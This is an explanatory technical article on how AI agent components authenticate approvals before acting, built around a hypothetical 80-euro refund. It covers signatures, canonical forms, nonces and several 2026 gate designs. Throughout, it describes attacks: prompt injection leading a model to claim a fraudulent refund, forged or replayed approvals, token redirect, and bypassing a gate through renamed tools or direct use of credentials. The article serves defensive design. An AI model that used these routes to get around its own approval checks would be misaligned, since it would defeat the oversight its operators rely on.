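# Authenticating authorisations between AI agent components and external services: when a signature is needed

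## What an authorisation object is and what can go wrong with it

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending an email or moving money, and other software carries them out. Because the model may choose badly, many developers put a check between the choice and the action. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, cite a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval at run time. The check may be a person pressing a button or a program applying rules, and its result has to reach the software that performs the action. An authorisation object is the data that carries this result. It grants permission for a particular action or a bounded set of actions.

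Authenticating an authorisation object means confirming who issued it and that nobody has changed it since. Designers disagree about when the receiving software can assume both and when it needs cryptographic proof.

### A refund of 80 euros

Consider an online shop whose support agent answers customers' messages. A customer writes that a lamp from order 417 arrived broken. The model reads the message and proposes a refund of 80 euros. The proposal goes to the gate, the component that decides whether a proposed action may go ahead. This gate applies a few fixed rules: the order exists, the customer paid at least 80 euros for it, nobody has refunded it before, and the sum is below the shop's limit for automatic refunds. The proposal passes, and the gate issues an authorisation object:

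```
action:  refund
order:   417
amount:  80.00 EUR
payee:   customer-2291
issuer:  refund-gate
expiry:  2026-10-07 14:05 UTC
nonce:   9f3a61c4
```

The executor, the component that carries out actions, receives this record together with the proposed call. Here the executor is also the verifier, meaning the component that checks an authorisation object before acting on it. If the check succeeds, the executor calls the payment service, an outside company's system that moves the money. The payment service never sees the record. It acts because the executor presents the shop's own credential, and that credential would work equally well for a refund of 8,000 euros. Only the record, and the care with which the executor checks it, confines the payment to 80 euros on order 417. (In some designs the payment service checks the object itself and so becomes the verifier.)

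The model's proposal has no authority, even if it contains the same action, order, amount and payee as the gate's record. *AID-Guard* (2026), a design for authorising agents' actions, likewise lets a model draft the list of actions for a user to approve, but treats the draft as "unsigned and non-authoritative".

Developers keep the authorisation decision away from the model because people can persuade models to take actions they shouldn't. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes software that checks each of an agent's calls against a written policy before the call runs, and reports a trial in which attackers competed for a $5,000 bounty. Under a permissive policy, social engineering succeeded against the model 74.6% of the time. Under a restrictive policy, a comparable group of attackers failed in all 879 attempts. These figures measure how often persuasion succeeded under each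 policy, not whether an attacker could have forged the checker's approval.

### Four questions about one record

An engineer who calls an authorisation "valid" may have any of four questions in mind:

1. Origin: did the gate issue this object?
2. Integrity: has anyone altered it since?
3. Coverage: does it permit exactly the action that the executor is about to perform?
4. Validity: does the permission still hold, or has it expired, run out or been withdrawn?

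Cryptography deals directly with origin and integrity, and a few terms explain how.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two different inputs that give the same hash, so changing a record changes its hash. A hash alone doesn't show who created a record, because anyone can compute a hash. An attacker who changes 80 to 8,000 in the refund record can compute a new hash and replace the old one.

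A secret key closes that gap, because whoever holds it can produce results that nobody else can. A key is a value that determines what a cryptographic algorithm does with its input. A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag that the issuer computes from the data and a secret key. The verifier holds the same key, computes the tag again and compares the two, so anyone who can check a MAC can also create one. For this reason, the *message authentication code (MAC)* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says that MACs provide authenticity and integrity "but not non-repudiation protection". Non-repudiation is the ability to show an outsider that one particular party, and no other, produced the data.

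A digital signature uses two matching keys. The gate signs with a private key that only it holds. The executor checks the signature with a public key, which anyone may have but no one can use to create a signature.

NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) describes two main uses of signatures: detecting unauthorised changes to data (integrity) and authenticating the signatory (origin). Both depend on the verifier having the right public key. In the standard's example, a stranger can generate a working key pair, sign data with it and claim that the signature is the US President's. Similarly, an attacker who can replace the gate's public key in the executor's settings can sign refund authorisations that the executor will accept as the gate's.

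### Coverage and validity

The signature on the refund record still verifies even if the executor sends the payment service a different order number and sum, so somebody has to compare the record with the call. European payment rules require a version of this comparison for human payers. The code that a payer enters must be linked to a specific amount and payee, and changing either invalidates the code. Kodathala and colleagues apply the rule to agents and require that an approval commit to exactly the action that executes.

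Comparing two actions by their hashes only works if equal actions are encoded as identical bytes. JSON, the text format in which most agent software exchanges data, does not guarantee this. One component may write the order before the amount and another the reverse, or one may write 80.00 and another 80. A canonical form is a single agreed byte representation that removes such differences. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, specifies one for JSON, with no spaces between elements, a fixed number format and sorted fields. Both versions of the refund then become `{"amount":80,"order":417}`. The scheme does not interpret the fields, so "80 euros" and "8,000 cents" would still give different hashes, and the shop would need its own rule to treat them as the same refund.

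Some products never record enough for the comparison. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) traced what several production agents store when a user approves an action, using their source code. The agents kept different fractions of what the user had seen, and Goose kept only the identity of the tool. In the shop, that record would permit the refund tool to be used for any order and any sum.

An authorisation's validity depends on facts outside the record. To enforce the expiry field, the executor needs to check a clock it can trust. To accept each nonce only once, as intended, it needs to remember which nonces it has already accepted. The record can't show whether the authorisation was later withdrawn, because the gate wrote it before the withdrawal. A signature protects the expiry and the nonce from tampering, but the executor still has to enforce them.

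*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) offers some evidence that these failures occur even when the executor holds a genuine approval. It examined 17 published security advisories, each about a product that caused a lasting effect outside the scope of an approval or policy. In 12, the product did more than the approval named, displayed or recorded. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after something it depended on had changed, such as a script or a configuration entry. The selection rules excluded forged and self-granted approvals, so the count cannot show whether forgery is more or less common than these failures.

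### Five attacks on the refund

| Attack | What happens to the refund | Does the gate's signature stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | A component other than the gate writes a complete record for a refund that nobody approved | Yes, if the executor rejects unsigned records and has the right public key |
| Alteration | The gate approves 80 euros, but the record that reaches the executor reads 8,000 | Yes, on the same conditions |
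| Replay | The executor receives the genuine record twice and pays 80 euros twice | No; the executor must remember used nonces |
| Use by another component | A copy goes to the tool that issues store credit, which honours it too | No; the record must name its intended executor, and each executor must check the name |
| Use after withdrawal | The fraud team cancels the approval at 14:01 and the executor pays at 14:03 | No; the executor must learn of the cancellation |

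Whether invention and alteration are possible depends on who can write to the record on its way from the gate to the executor. When data crosses a trust boundary, the receiver can no longer assume that only trusted code wrote it. Kodathala and colleagues draw this boundary around the user's phone and the machine that runs the gate. They place the model, its tools, the chat window, the computer that runs the agent and every credential on that computer outside it. If the shop's refund record passes through anything outside the boundary, the executor has to allow for both attacks.

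A replay attack, as NIST's glossary defines it, involves capturing access-control information and sending it again. Software can cause the same harm without an attacker. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with one confirmation to transfer 500 dollars. The transfer succeeds, but the acknowledgement is lost and the agent asks again. An issuer that tracks only used tokens may then issue a new one, and the money moves a second time even though each token worked only once. In the paper's 10,152 simulated runs with three families of models, uncertain outcomes like this frequently led agents to repeat a call. A nonce in the refund record would stop the executor from accepting that record again, but it would not stop the gate from issuing a second record, with a new nonce, for the same lamp. To prevent that, the gate needs its own persistent log of what it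 has already approved.

Another component can use the refund record because, as written, it is a bearer token, a credential that works for whoever holds it. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, describe how programs on the web present such tokens to access a user's data. They warn of "token redirect", in which an attacker presents a token meant for one server to another server that wrongly accepts it. They tell issuers to name the intended recipient in the token, and recommend a lifetime of an hour or less. A short lifetime reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, since a program can present a stolen refund record within milliseconds. A stricter remedy is proof of possession, which requires the presenter to show control of a particular key as well. Xu and colleagues include the executor, the session and the task in their version of the record, along with the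 user, the operation and its full arguments.

An authorisation may be withdrawn after the executor has checked it but before the action takes effect. At 14:01 the executor may already have checked the record and queued the payment. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) adopts a rule from earlier work on temporary permissions. If a call received permission before the withdrawal and is still under way, the system must either establish whether the withdrawal came before or after the effect, or check the permission again immediately at the effect. For the shop, this means checking just before the money moves, because a check made when the payment was queued would miss a later withdrawal.

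### The confused deputy

An attacker may not need to touch the record. They can instead exploit a confused deputy, a component that has authority and is induced to use it for someone who lacks it. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The company's compiler had permission to write files in its home directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

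Nobody had forged anything, and Hardy insists that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it. He traces the fault to the compiler's authority "stemming from two sources", the user who ran it and its own licence. The compiler had no way to specify which authority to use for which file.

This can happen in two places in the refund system. The executor holds the shop's payment credential, so if it accepts any well-formed record, it will spend the shop's money for anyone who can write one. The gate has the authority to approve refunds. If a customer hides an instruction in a message, the model may output a claim that the shop has promised 8,000 euros. If the gate relies on that claim instead of the order database, it will issue a genuine approval for a fraudulent refund. A signature helps the executor reject forged records, but it doesn't prevent the gate's error because the approval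 is genuine.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models are worse deputies than Hardy's compiler. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, he writes, but a model is "inherently confusable" because it has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. He advises designers to use deterministic safeguards outside the model to limit what the system can do. The shop's gate is such a safeguard, as long as its rules are applied to the order itself and not to the model's account of it.

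Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. An authorisation object similarly combines the name of a thing with permission to act on it. In Hardy's systems, the operating system stopped programs from forging capabilities, but a record passed between an agent's components has no such protection unless the designers add it.

Some designers keep the object as an unsigned record inside a single process that runs only trusted code. Others have the gate sign the object, so that the executor can check it however it arrived. Others protect the connection between the gate and the executor. A fourth option is to send only an opaque reference, an identifier whose content grants no authority, which the executor resolves by asking the gate or a trusted store.

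## The case for unsigned objects inside one trusted process

The simplest design leaves the refund record unsigned. The gate and the executor are two functions in the same process, a running program whose memory the operating system isolates from other programs. The gate writes the record into this memory and the executor reads it there. The record never crosses a network or passes through the model, so nobody outside the process has a chance to change it.

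Adding a signature would not make the shop's record any safer. The gate needs the private key to sign, so the key sits in the process's memory, along with the executor's copy of the public key, the code that checks signatures and the shop's payment credential. To change 80 euros to 8,000 in the record, an attacker has to run code in the process or exploit a bug that gives similar control over its memory. An attacker with that much access can read the private key and sign a false record, replace the checking function with one that accepts everything, or take the payment credential and call the payment service directly. An attacker without that access can't change the record, even if it is unsigned.

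Keeping the private key in a separate hardware device helps only a little. The attacker can no longer copy the key, but they can still skip the check or use the payment credential.

The argument has a gap, because some bugs let an outsider change a record without giving them control of the process. If the shop's executor filled in missing details by copying every field of the model's proposal onto the approved record, a customer who persuaded the model to write `amount: 8000` could overwrite the approved amount without seeing a key. A signature check after the copying would catch this. The shop can also prevent it by making the record read-only and having the executor take every argument from the record instead of from the model. This fix removes the bug and needs no keys, but programmers have to remember to apply it wherever they use the record.

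### What stops other code from forging the object

A memory-safe language can prevent forgery without a signature. Code can use an object only through a reference, and it can't forge one because the language doesn't let a program turn an arbitrary number into a memory address. The object-capability model, which goes back to work by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn in 1966, treats these references as permissions. Code can hold a reference only if it had the reference when the program started, created the object, received the reference from its own creator, or got it from other code that already held it.

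In the shop's process, the gate would create an approval object for the refund and pass a reference to the executor, which accepts only references to objects the gate created. The model produces only text, so the executor would reject even a perfect copy of the record with the right nonce. This is close to Hardy's capability, except that the programming language, not the operating system, prevents forgery.

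Popular languages don't fully enforce the model. Java and C# let code use reflection to inspect and alter a program's objects, and any module can import a library that opens files. Joe-E and Caja, restricted versions of Java and JavaScript, close these loopholes. Python, the language of many agent frameworks, lets any module replace another module's functions while the program runs. A Python plug-in could therefore swap the gate for a function that approves everything, so the unsigned record is safe only if the shop can trust all the code in the same process.

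The kernel, the core of the operating system, offers stronger protection because ordinary programs can't write to its memory. When a program opens a file or a network connection, the kernel adds an entry to a table it keeps for that process and returns the entry's number, called a file descriptor. The number grants no access by itself, so a program that makes up the number 7 gets nothing unless the kernel has already put an entry at position 7 in that program's table.

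A process can also pass a descriptor to another process on the same machine over a Unix-domain socket, which is a local connection. The kernel adds a matching entry to the receiver's table. The receiver may get a different number, but the entry leads to the same open file or connection. This transfers authority without a signature because the kernel does the copying and neither process can write to the tables.

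The shop could use this to keep its payment credential out of the executor. A small payment helper would hold the credential and create a private connection that triggers one refund of 80 euros on order 417. The gate would pass the other end of that connection to the executor, which could then trigger only that refund. The kernel controls which processes can use the connection but doesn't interpret the messages sent over it, so the helper has to enforce the amount and close the connection after one use. Some operating systems, such as seL4, control access to all of a program's resources this way. However, the descriptor for the connection has no meaning on another machine.

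### Context-to-Execution Integrity

A host program can also keep approvals in its own records and never let the model write to them. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a detailed design of this kind. The attacker in this design can write anything the agent reads, including web pages, error logs, tool outputs and stored memories, but can't change the policy, the user's stated objective, the privileged tools or the host program.

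The host handles each proposed action in six steps. Applied to the refund, they would work like this:

1. The host converts the proposal into a manifest, a canonical record of the action. The manifest includes a hash of the action, a nonce, the policy version and the state of the system against which the host will check the action.
2. The host checks where each important field came from. The order number came from a customer's message, so the host can use it only after trusted code has confirmed the order and released the number for that one field. The word "approved" in the same message can never fill an approval field.
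3. The host checks the effect of any content that the tool will interpret, such as a database command or a change to source code. It works out what the content would do and requires an authorisation for exactly that effect. A refund consists of plain values, so a hash of them is enough.
4. The host looks for an invocation capability, a record that permits this call to happen now. The capability names the tool and the operation, limits retries and has an expiry time. It applies to this manifest only.
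5. A ledger marks the capability as used and returns a lease, which is permission to execute. If two calls try to use the same capability at the same moment, only one gets a lease.
6. The host runs the tool with the lease, through a route that it controls.

The field check covers values that an attacker's text influenced as well as values copied from it. If that text led the model to choose a particular tool, the host treats the choice as the attacker's, even though the tool's name came from a trusted list.

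In the appendix, the invocation capability is part of the host's state. The gate picks one capability, the ledger consumes it against the manifest's hash, and only the resulting lease can reach the tool. The appendix doesn't describe a signature or MAC, but it doesn't rule one out. The hash only has to match an entry in a ledger that the attacker can't write to.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, by the same author, describes a design that collects evidence from several services, such as one that grants approvals and another that tracks a document's version. Each service signs its own claim. Together, the two designs leave records unsigned inside one trusted host and add signatures when claims come from separate services.

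Santos-Grueiro tested the six-step design in 400 episodes of coding agents working on software repositories. The agents completed the task safely in 231. In another 73, they produced output the host couldn't parse. In 61, the proposed change received no authorisation, and in 35 the agent carried out an authorised change that didn't solve the task. No unauthorised field value, effect or call got through.

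That zero is informative only if models sometimes propose forbidden actions, and in related tests they did. Four open-weight models freely wrote 240 actions, which included 45 unauthorised field values and 16 unauthorised calls, and the host executed none of the unauthorised ones. In a further 192 cases, checking only the data's format allowed an unauthorised execution every time. The ledger also appears to matter, because a simpler mechanism with permissions for individual fields but no ledger rejected only 10 of 20 test attacks, while the full design rejected all 20.

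None of these tests included an attack on the host. Santos-Grueiro assumes a trusted host program and acknowledges that a compromised one could misreport where data came from. The results therefore support using unsigned approvals when an attacker controls only what the agent reads. They don't measure what a signature would add once an attacker is inside the process. In that situation, the case for unsigned approvals still rests on the argument that the attacker could read the key or skip the check.

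### How agent frameworks hold approvals

Widely used agent frameworks also rely on the host program to connect an approval with an action. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* describes how several of them do this. LangChain's component for human approval (version 1.4.4) matches the reviewer's decisions to the pending calls by position, so a decision doesn't have to name its call. If refunds for orders 417 and 418 are waiting, in that order, and the reviewer returns "approve, reject", the shop refunds only order 417.

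OpenHands, a framework for coding agents, executes every pending action once the user has confirmed (version 1.47.0). OpenAI's Agents SDK (version 0.23.1) is stricter. Before running a call, it looks up a decision by the call's identifier and by a fingerprint, a short value that represents the call's arguments. If an amount in the arguments changed from 80 to 8,000 after the approval, the fingerprint would change too and the lookup would find no approval.

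These rules differ in how precisely they match an approval to an action, and an imprecise match can let the wrong action run even when the approval is genuine. Each rule matches the two without a signature and relies on the host to keep a list or table intact, which is reasonable while only trusted code can write to it.

The paper found that neither LangChain nor OpenHands checks again, when a tool runs, whether the approval still holds. It found no forged approvals in either framework. In LangChain tests where authority lapsed between approval and execution, the ordinary version made 28 changes, across 23 runs, that a version with a fresh check blocked. Signatures wouldn't have prevented those changes, because the approvals were genuine.

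### Conditions for leaving the object unsigned

The case for an unsigned object holds only while four things are true of the system. An engineer can check each of them:

- The gate and the executor run in one process. To check, list every process that handles the approval between the decision and the action. There should be only one, unless the kernel carries the authority between them as a descriptor.
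- The process contains only trusted code. It loads no plug-ins from outsiders and runs no code that a model wrote. To check, go through everything the process loads and find out where it runs any scripts that the model produces.
- No route leads to the tool except through the gate. To check, find every component that can read the tool's credential, then try to call the tool without an approval. The call should fail.
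- The program never saves the object and reloads it. To check, restart the program while it holds an unused approval. If the approval survives, the program has stored it somewhere.

Agents that can write a script and immediately run it make it harder to keep untrusted code out of the process. A script that runs in the gate's process can do everything the gate can. Developers can instead run the script in a separate process or container, which leaves the approval records in the trusted process.

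Developers can easily start saving approvals without thinking of it as a security decision. A manager may take hours to approve a refund, so the program writes the pending refund and any decision to a database and shuts down in the meantime. When the program reloads them, the shop has to trust everyone who can write to that database.

Closing every other route to the tool probably takes the most work. Santos-Grueiro lists checks for seven kinds of tool, from files and shell commands to package installation. For example, direct file operations must fail or pass through the gate, and a second client for the same network service must meet the same policy. The design offers no protection on any route a deployment leaves open.

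Writing the gate's rules is also error-prone. An audit of the design's own policies, which covered 24 tool endpoints, initially produced 18 findings, including overly broad permissions and rules that accepted an approval in ordinary language. After corrections, the audit found no remaining blockers, but someone adapting the design to a shop would have to write and audit new rules.

The conditions also have to stay true as the software changes. A developer who later adds a plug-in may have no reason to look at the approval code, and no test will fail if the plug-in breaks one of the conditions. This is probably the best practical reason to sign an object before it needs a signature.

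### Microsoft's in-process gate

Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit checks agents' actions against written policies. *Governance at the Speed of Agents* (Siddique, 2026) describes how developers add it to an agent as middleware, a set of functions that the agent framework calls around each action. The check runs in the same process as the agent. One sample application is a retail customer-service agent with rules against refund fraud, much like the shop's.

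The toolkit uses signatures for some purposes but not for this one. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, written before version 4.0 of the toolkit, lists signature verification as overhead for messages between agents. For a single agent in one process, the only overhead it lists is the policy check.

Microsoft says the toolkit's enforcement boundary is the Python interpreter, as it is for LangChain and other Python frameworks. The toolkit uses operating-system terms such as "kernel" and "signals" only as metaphors. It provides no isolation by the operating system or the hardware, so hostile code in the interpreter could interfere with the gate. For high-security uses, Microsoft recommends running each agent in a separate container. This protects agents from one another, but a gate that runs inside the agent's container and interpreter is still exposed to any hostile code there.

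Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* warns that a tool with an unexpected name can bypass rules that refer to tools by name. If the shop's policy restricts `issue_refund` and a developer registers the same function as `goodwill_credit`, the restriction doesn't cover the new name. The toolkit also allows every action by default if the developer hasn't loaded any policies, and Microsoft warns that the dashboard may still show the agent as "governed". Microsoft recommends a strict mode, which blocks anything the policy doesn't explicitly allow.

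The toolkit also doesn't track which keys and tokens an agent holds, so a developer can't rely on it to discover that the agent's own code can access the shop's payment credential.

Signed approvals would fix none of these problems. If a policy is missing or a tool name is unexpected, the gate approves the action, and it would sign that approval too. The agent's code can also use the payment credential to bypass the gate.

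*Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), a post on a Microsoft blog, describes a deployment in which the agent and the toolkit run in separate containers and communicate over a local network connection. This prevents code in the agent's process from overwriting the gate's functions. But the gate must send its decision over that connection, so the agent's side can no longer rely on shared memory to show that the gate wrote it.

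## The case for signing the authorisation object

When the gate and the executor communicate over a network, a digital signature can show the executor that the gate wrote the record, as shared memory does inside one process. A signed record can pass through a message queue, a database or even the model's own context. If anything on the way changes 80 euros to 8,000, the signature no longer verifies.

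People who favour signing value it because the check doesn't depend on trusting whatever carries the record. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which an intermediary program carries signed data between web services. They argue that the intermediary doesn't need to be trusted, because it holds none of the services' private keys and so can't forge their data. The same argument applies to the model. If a customer deceives the shop's model, the model might lose a refund record or send it to the wrong tool, but it can't produce a new one that passes the check.

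With a signature, the executor also doesn't have to contact the gate, a point Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) make about their own signed permissions in *AGENTCAP*. This helps when the gate is offline or made its decision much earlier. Wang (2026), in *ZeroGate*, gives the example of a team that finishes a report before its release time. An approval service reviews and signs the exact upload while the team waits. At the release time, software next to the uploader checks the signature without asking the approval service again.

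The signed record is also useful if the shop and an auditor later disagree about the refund. The auditor can use the public key to confirm that someone with the gate's private key approved those details. A MAC couldn't confirm that the approval came from the gate, because the executor could have created the MAC too.

### Building a signed refund authorisation

The gate builds the object in five steps:

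1. **Fix the action.** The gate writes down every detail that affects the outcome: the operation, order, amount, currency and payee. A signature over "refund order 417" alone would be valid for any sum.
2. **Put the action in canonical form.** Using the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (RFC 8785), the gate turns the action into agreed bytes:

```
{"action":"refund","amount":"80.00","currency":"EUR","order":417,"payee":"customer-2291"}
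```

3. **Hash the canonical form.** The gate computes a SHA-256 hash, which is 32 bytes long and identifies this action.
4. **Add the terms of use.** The gate adds its own name, the name of its key, the intended verifier, an expiry time and a nonce. It puts these fields and the hash in canonical form too.
5. **Sign.** The gate places a fixed label before the result and signs both with Ed25519, a common signature scheme with 64-byte signatures.

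In symbols, where JCS is the canonicalisation and ‖ joins two strings:

```
h = SHA-256( JCS(action) )
m = JCS( {h, issuer, key, verifier, expiry, nonce} )
signature = Sign( private key, label ‖ m )
```

The gate therefore signs these two lines, with the real hash in place of `h`:

```
shop.refund-authorisation.v1
{"action_hash":"h","expiry":"2026-10-07T14:05:00Z","issuer":"refund-gate","key":"gate-key-7","nonce":"9f3a61c4","verifier":"refund-executor"}
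```

The label stops anyone from passing off a log entry, or anything else the gate signed, as a refund authorisation. ZeroGate uses the same technique, with the label `osuite.zerogate.pass.v1`.

An authorisation object that fixes the exact action permits only that action. In Wang's example, a policy allows refunds of up to 60 units on an order. If the issuer signs a pass for 40, nobody can use it to refund 30, even though the policy allows that amount. The shop could instead sign a limit, such as "up to 80 euros", but the executor would then have to compare amounts, because the hash of a smaller refund would not match.

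The shop needs a fixed way to write amounts (here, text with two decimal places) and a rule for empty fields. *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF (Internet Engineering Task Force), defines a format for signed records of decisions. It requires the first record in a chain to omit a field that later records contain. Writing the field as null would produce different bytes and therefore a different signature.

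ZeroGate sorts the fields but doesn't claim to follow RFC 8785. Sorting is enough while the same codebase signs and checks the approvals. If another company wrote its own verifier, small differences in how the two programs wrote numbers or text could make genuine approvals fail.

### Checking the object before paying

The executor should check the object in this order:

1. **Read the record strictly.** The executor rejects missing, unknown or repeated fields. Two programs may pick different values from a repeated field, so one could check 80 euros while the other pays 8,000.
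2. **Choose the key.** The executor looks up the issuer and the key's name in its own settings. It never accepts a public key that arrives with the record.
3. **Verify the signature** over the label and the canonical record.
4. **Check the intended verifier.** The store-credit tool would stop here, because the record names the refund executor.
5. **Check the expiry and the nonce.** The expiry time must lie in the future, and the executor must not have accepted the nonce before.
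6. **Compare the approved action with the outgoing request.** The executor takes the request that it is about to send to the payment service, rebuilds the canonical action from it, hashes the result and compares this hash with the one in the record.

If every check succeeds, the executor marks the nonce as used and sends that request unchanged.

The settings in step 2 also need to state what each issuer may approve. IETF's *APS* (2026), another draft, defines an "agent passport" that an agent signs itself and that lists capabilities under `self_asserted`. A valid signature on this passport shows that the key holder made those claims. The draft keeps the owner's authority in a separate record. An executor that accepted any validly signed list of permissions would let agents authorise themselves.

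Step 5 is easy to get slightly wrong. An earlier version of ZeroGate read the clock before waiting for access to its database, so it could accept a pass that expired during the wait. Wang found the error with a test that kept the gate waiting until a pass had expired. The corrected gate reads the clock after the wait and rejects the pass.

In step 6, the executor has to work from the real request. If it copied the hash or the amount from the authorisation, it would be comparing the authorisation with itself. ZeroGate recomputes the hash and length of the data it is about to upload, then rebuilds the action from them. This is harder for a refund, because the payment service may expect an amount in cents and its own payment number instead of an order number. The shop has to write code that translates these back into the approved terms. Wang warns that this code must establish the order, amount,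 currency and destination, and that recognising a refund button or web address is not enough.

### When a verifier accepts the wrong kind of proof

A hash without a key can't replace the signature, because anyone who edits the authorisation can recompute the hash. APort, the company that Uchibeke founded, offers a hosted version of its policy checker and a version that runs on the customer's machine. According to APort's *Security Model & Trust Boundaries*, the hosted version signs its decisions with Ed25519, while the local version adds only a SHA-256 hash and marks each decision "local-unsigned". APort says the hash reveals accidental damage and naive edits, but acknowledges that a sophisticated attacker can recompute it, though this takes little sophistication.

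A verifier can make the same mistake even when its designers intended to use a key. Microsoft fixed one such case in November 2014 with security bulletin MS14-068. Windows networks use a login protocol called Kerberos, in which a central server, the domain controller, issues tickets to users. Each ticket lists the user's groups, which other servers use to decide what the user may do, and a signature is supposed to protect this list. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of security flaws, explains that the controller didn't verify the signature correctly. An ordinary user could therefore forge the list and become an administrator of the whole network. Microsoft's *Additional information about CVE-2014-6324* (2014) reports that attackers were already exploiting the flaw in limited, targeted attacks.

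The missing check was on the type of proof. According to ADSecurity, a website about Windows security, the controller always accepted a ticket if its checksum was set to certain values. The types it accepted included MD5, a hash with no key, so the controller treated a value that anyone could compute as proof that a trusted server had written the list. The update corrected how Windows verifies these signatures, according to HKCERT's *Microsoft Windows Kerberos Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2014). The shop's executor would have the same fault if it accepted either "ed25519" or "sha256" in a `proof_type` field of the refund record.

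Some libraries for JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), a popular format for signed claims, made a similar error. Each JWT has a header that names the algorithm protecting it, and the format allows "none" for tokens that need no protection. These libraries used whichever algorithm the header named, so they accepted unsigned tokens where the developer expected signed ones.

Another version of the problem, called algorithm confusion, involves a real algorithm. When a verifier held a public key for checking signatures and received a token whose header named a MAC algorithm, some libraries used the public key as the MAC's secret key. Because the key was public, anyone could compute a tag that passed.

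*JSON Web Token Best Current Practices* (Sheffer, Hardt and Jones, 2020), which the IETF published as RFC 8725, leaves the choice of algorithm to the verifier. A library must let the developer list the acceptable algorithms and must not use any others. Each key must work with exactly one algorithm. The refund object above follows these rules by having no algorithm field, and the executor's settings pair the gate's public key with Ed25519.

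### What three designs of 2026 sign

ZeroGate's signed object, the ActionPass, closely resembles the refund authorisation. It permits one exact action once and names the agent's session, the policy version and the permitted destination. A local gate verifies the signature and compares the pass with the outgoing request. Wang tested the design with 4,800 uploads to Microsoft's Azure cloud storage, and the stored data matched the approved hashes. Nobody was trying to substitute other data during these uploads, so the test shows that the pass works in normal use but doesn't measure how well it resists an attack.

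Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's design, AgentCap, signs a broader permission. Its policy engine issues a JWT that names the agent, session, action, resource and stated purpose, and sets an expiry time and an initial number of allowed calls. A gateway in front of the tools verifies the Ed25519 signature. It also checks how many calls remain and whether anyone has revoked the token, which the signature can't cover because both can change after the engine signs.

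The signed claims don't include an amount or a payee. In the paper's example banking policy, a token for sending money allows one call within 30 seconds. Before issuing it, the engine checks that the recipient doesn't come only from untrusted content, such as a document the agent read. But the token grants only permission to write to `bank_account/transfers`. A similar token in the shop would permit one refund, and its signature would still be valid if the amount changed from 80 to 8,000 after the engine's check. AgentCap therefore has to rely on its trusted wrapper, the program through which the agent calls its tools, to keep the arguments the same.

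AgentCap reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the attack success rate fell from 33.23% to zero. With the older GPT-4o, it fell from 45.63% to 5.09%. However, the paper assumes that attackers can't forge signatures or bypass the gateway, so the improvement probably comes from the policy rules, and the results provide little evidence about the value of signatures.

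Sharma and colleagues don't sign a permission at all. In their design, the user signs the text of a task, and web services sign the facts that other services need to carry it out. In one example, a user wants to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account, if the balance is over 1,000 dollars. The payment works as follows:

1. Both banks receive the signed task. Each uses a language model to translate it into code, and ordinary software derives from this code the call that the bank should expect.
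2. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns a signed "envelope" that contains the figure, 1,200 dollars, and a description of the call that produced it.
3. The agent asks Chase to pay 300 dollars and attaches the envelope.
4. Chase verifies Citi's signature, confirms that 1,200 is more than 1,000 and computes a quarter of it. The result matches the request, so Chase pays.

If the agent asks for 301 dollars or names another recipient, Chase asks the user for approval. In tests, the design accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and stopped all 634 calls in which the researchers had changed a value, substituted a tool or skipped a condition.

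For the refund, an employee could sign the task "refund what the customer paid for order 417". The order system would sign the figure of 80 euros, and the payment service would work out that it may pay this sum, without an approval from a gate. But the payment service would need to interpret the task correctly, and misinterpreting it could authorise the wrong refund even though every signature was genuine.

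The design also has a weakness in key distribution, because Sharma and colleagues' intermediary gives each service the others' public keys at startup. A hostile intermediary could substitute its own public key for Citi's, and Chase would then accept envelopes that the intermediary had signed. Their claim that nobody needs to trust the intermediary therefore holds only if the services can confirm one another's keys in some other way.

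### What the Open Agent Passport's signatures cover

The Open Agent Passport, the specification behind APort's policy checker, uses signatures on both passports and log entries. A registry signs the passport, a standing credential that lists what an agent may do. An example passport in Uchibeke's paper allows charges of up to 5,000 dollars each and 25,000 dollars a day. The policy checker verifies the registry's signature on every call, then returns its decision with a signed log entry that records the agent, the tool, its parameters, the decision and the time.

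The executor doesn't verify a signature on the permission for an individual call. In the paper's algorithm, the checker returns "ALLOW" and the agent framework runs the tool, with no step where the tool verifies the signed entry. Uchibeke states that the design depends on the framework to enforce the decision. For a single refund, the permission is therefore an ordinary return value, and the signature covers the audit record.

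Another APort document, the *Open Agent Passport (OAP) Specification*, would allow a stricter use. It puts the signature on the decision object itself, so an executor could verify that object before acting. However, the object in the specification's example, which expires after 300 seconds, contains no action, amount or payee. The executor could confirm that APort had allowed something for the holder of a particular passport, but not that it had allowed an 80-euro refund on order 417.

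APort mostly presents the signatures as evidence. *Open Agent Passport (OAP) v1.0*, an overview of the specification, describes signed decisions as "for audit trails". In an article about the product, APort shows a signed record of a refused refund and calls it "the compliance artifact". APort's security model also lists a secure HTTPS connection among the things users of the hosted version must trust, which suggests that the connection, more than the signature, protects a decision on its way to the agent.

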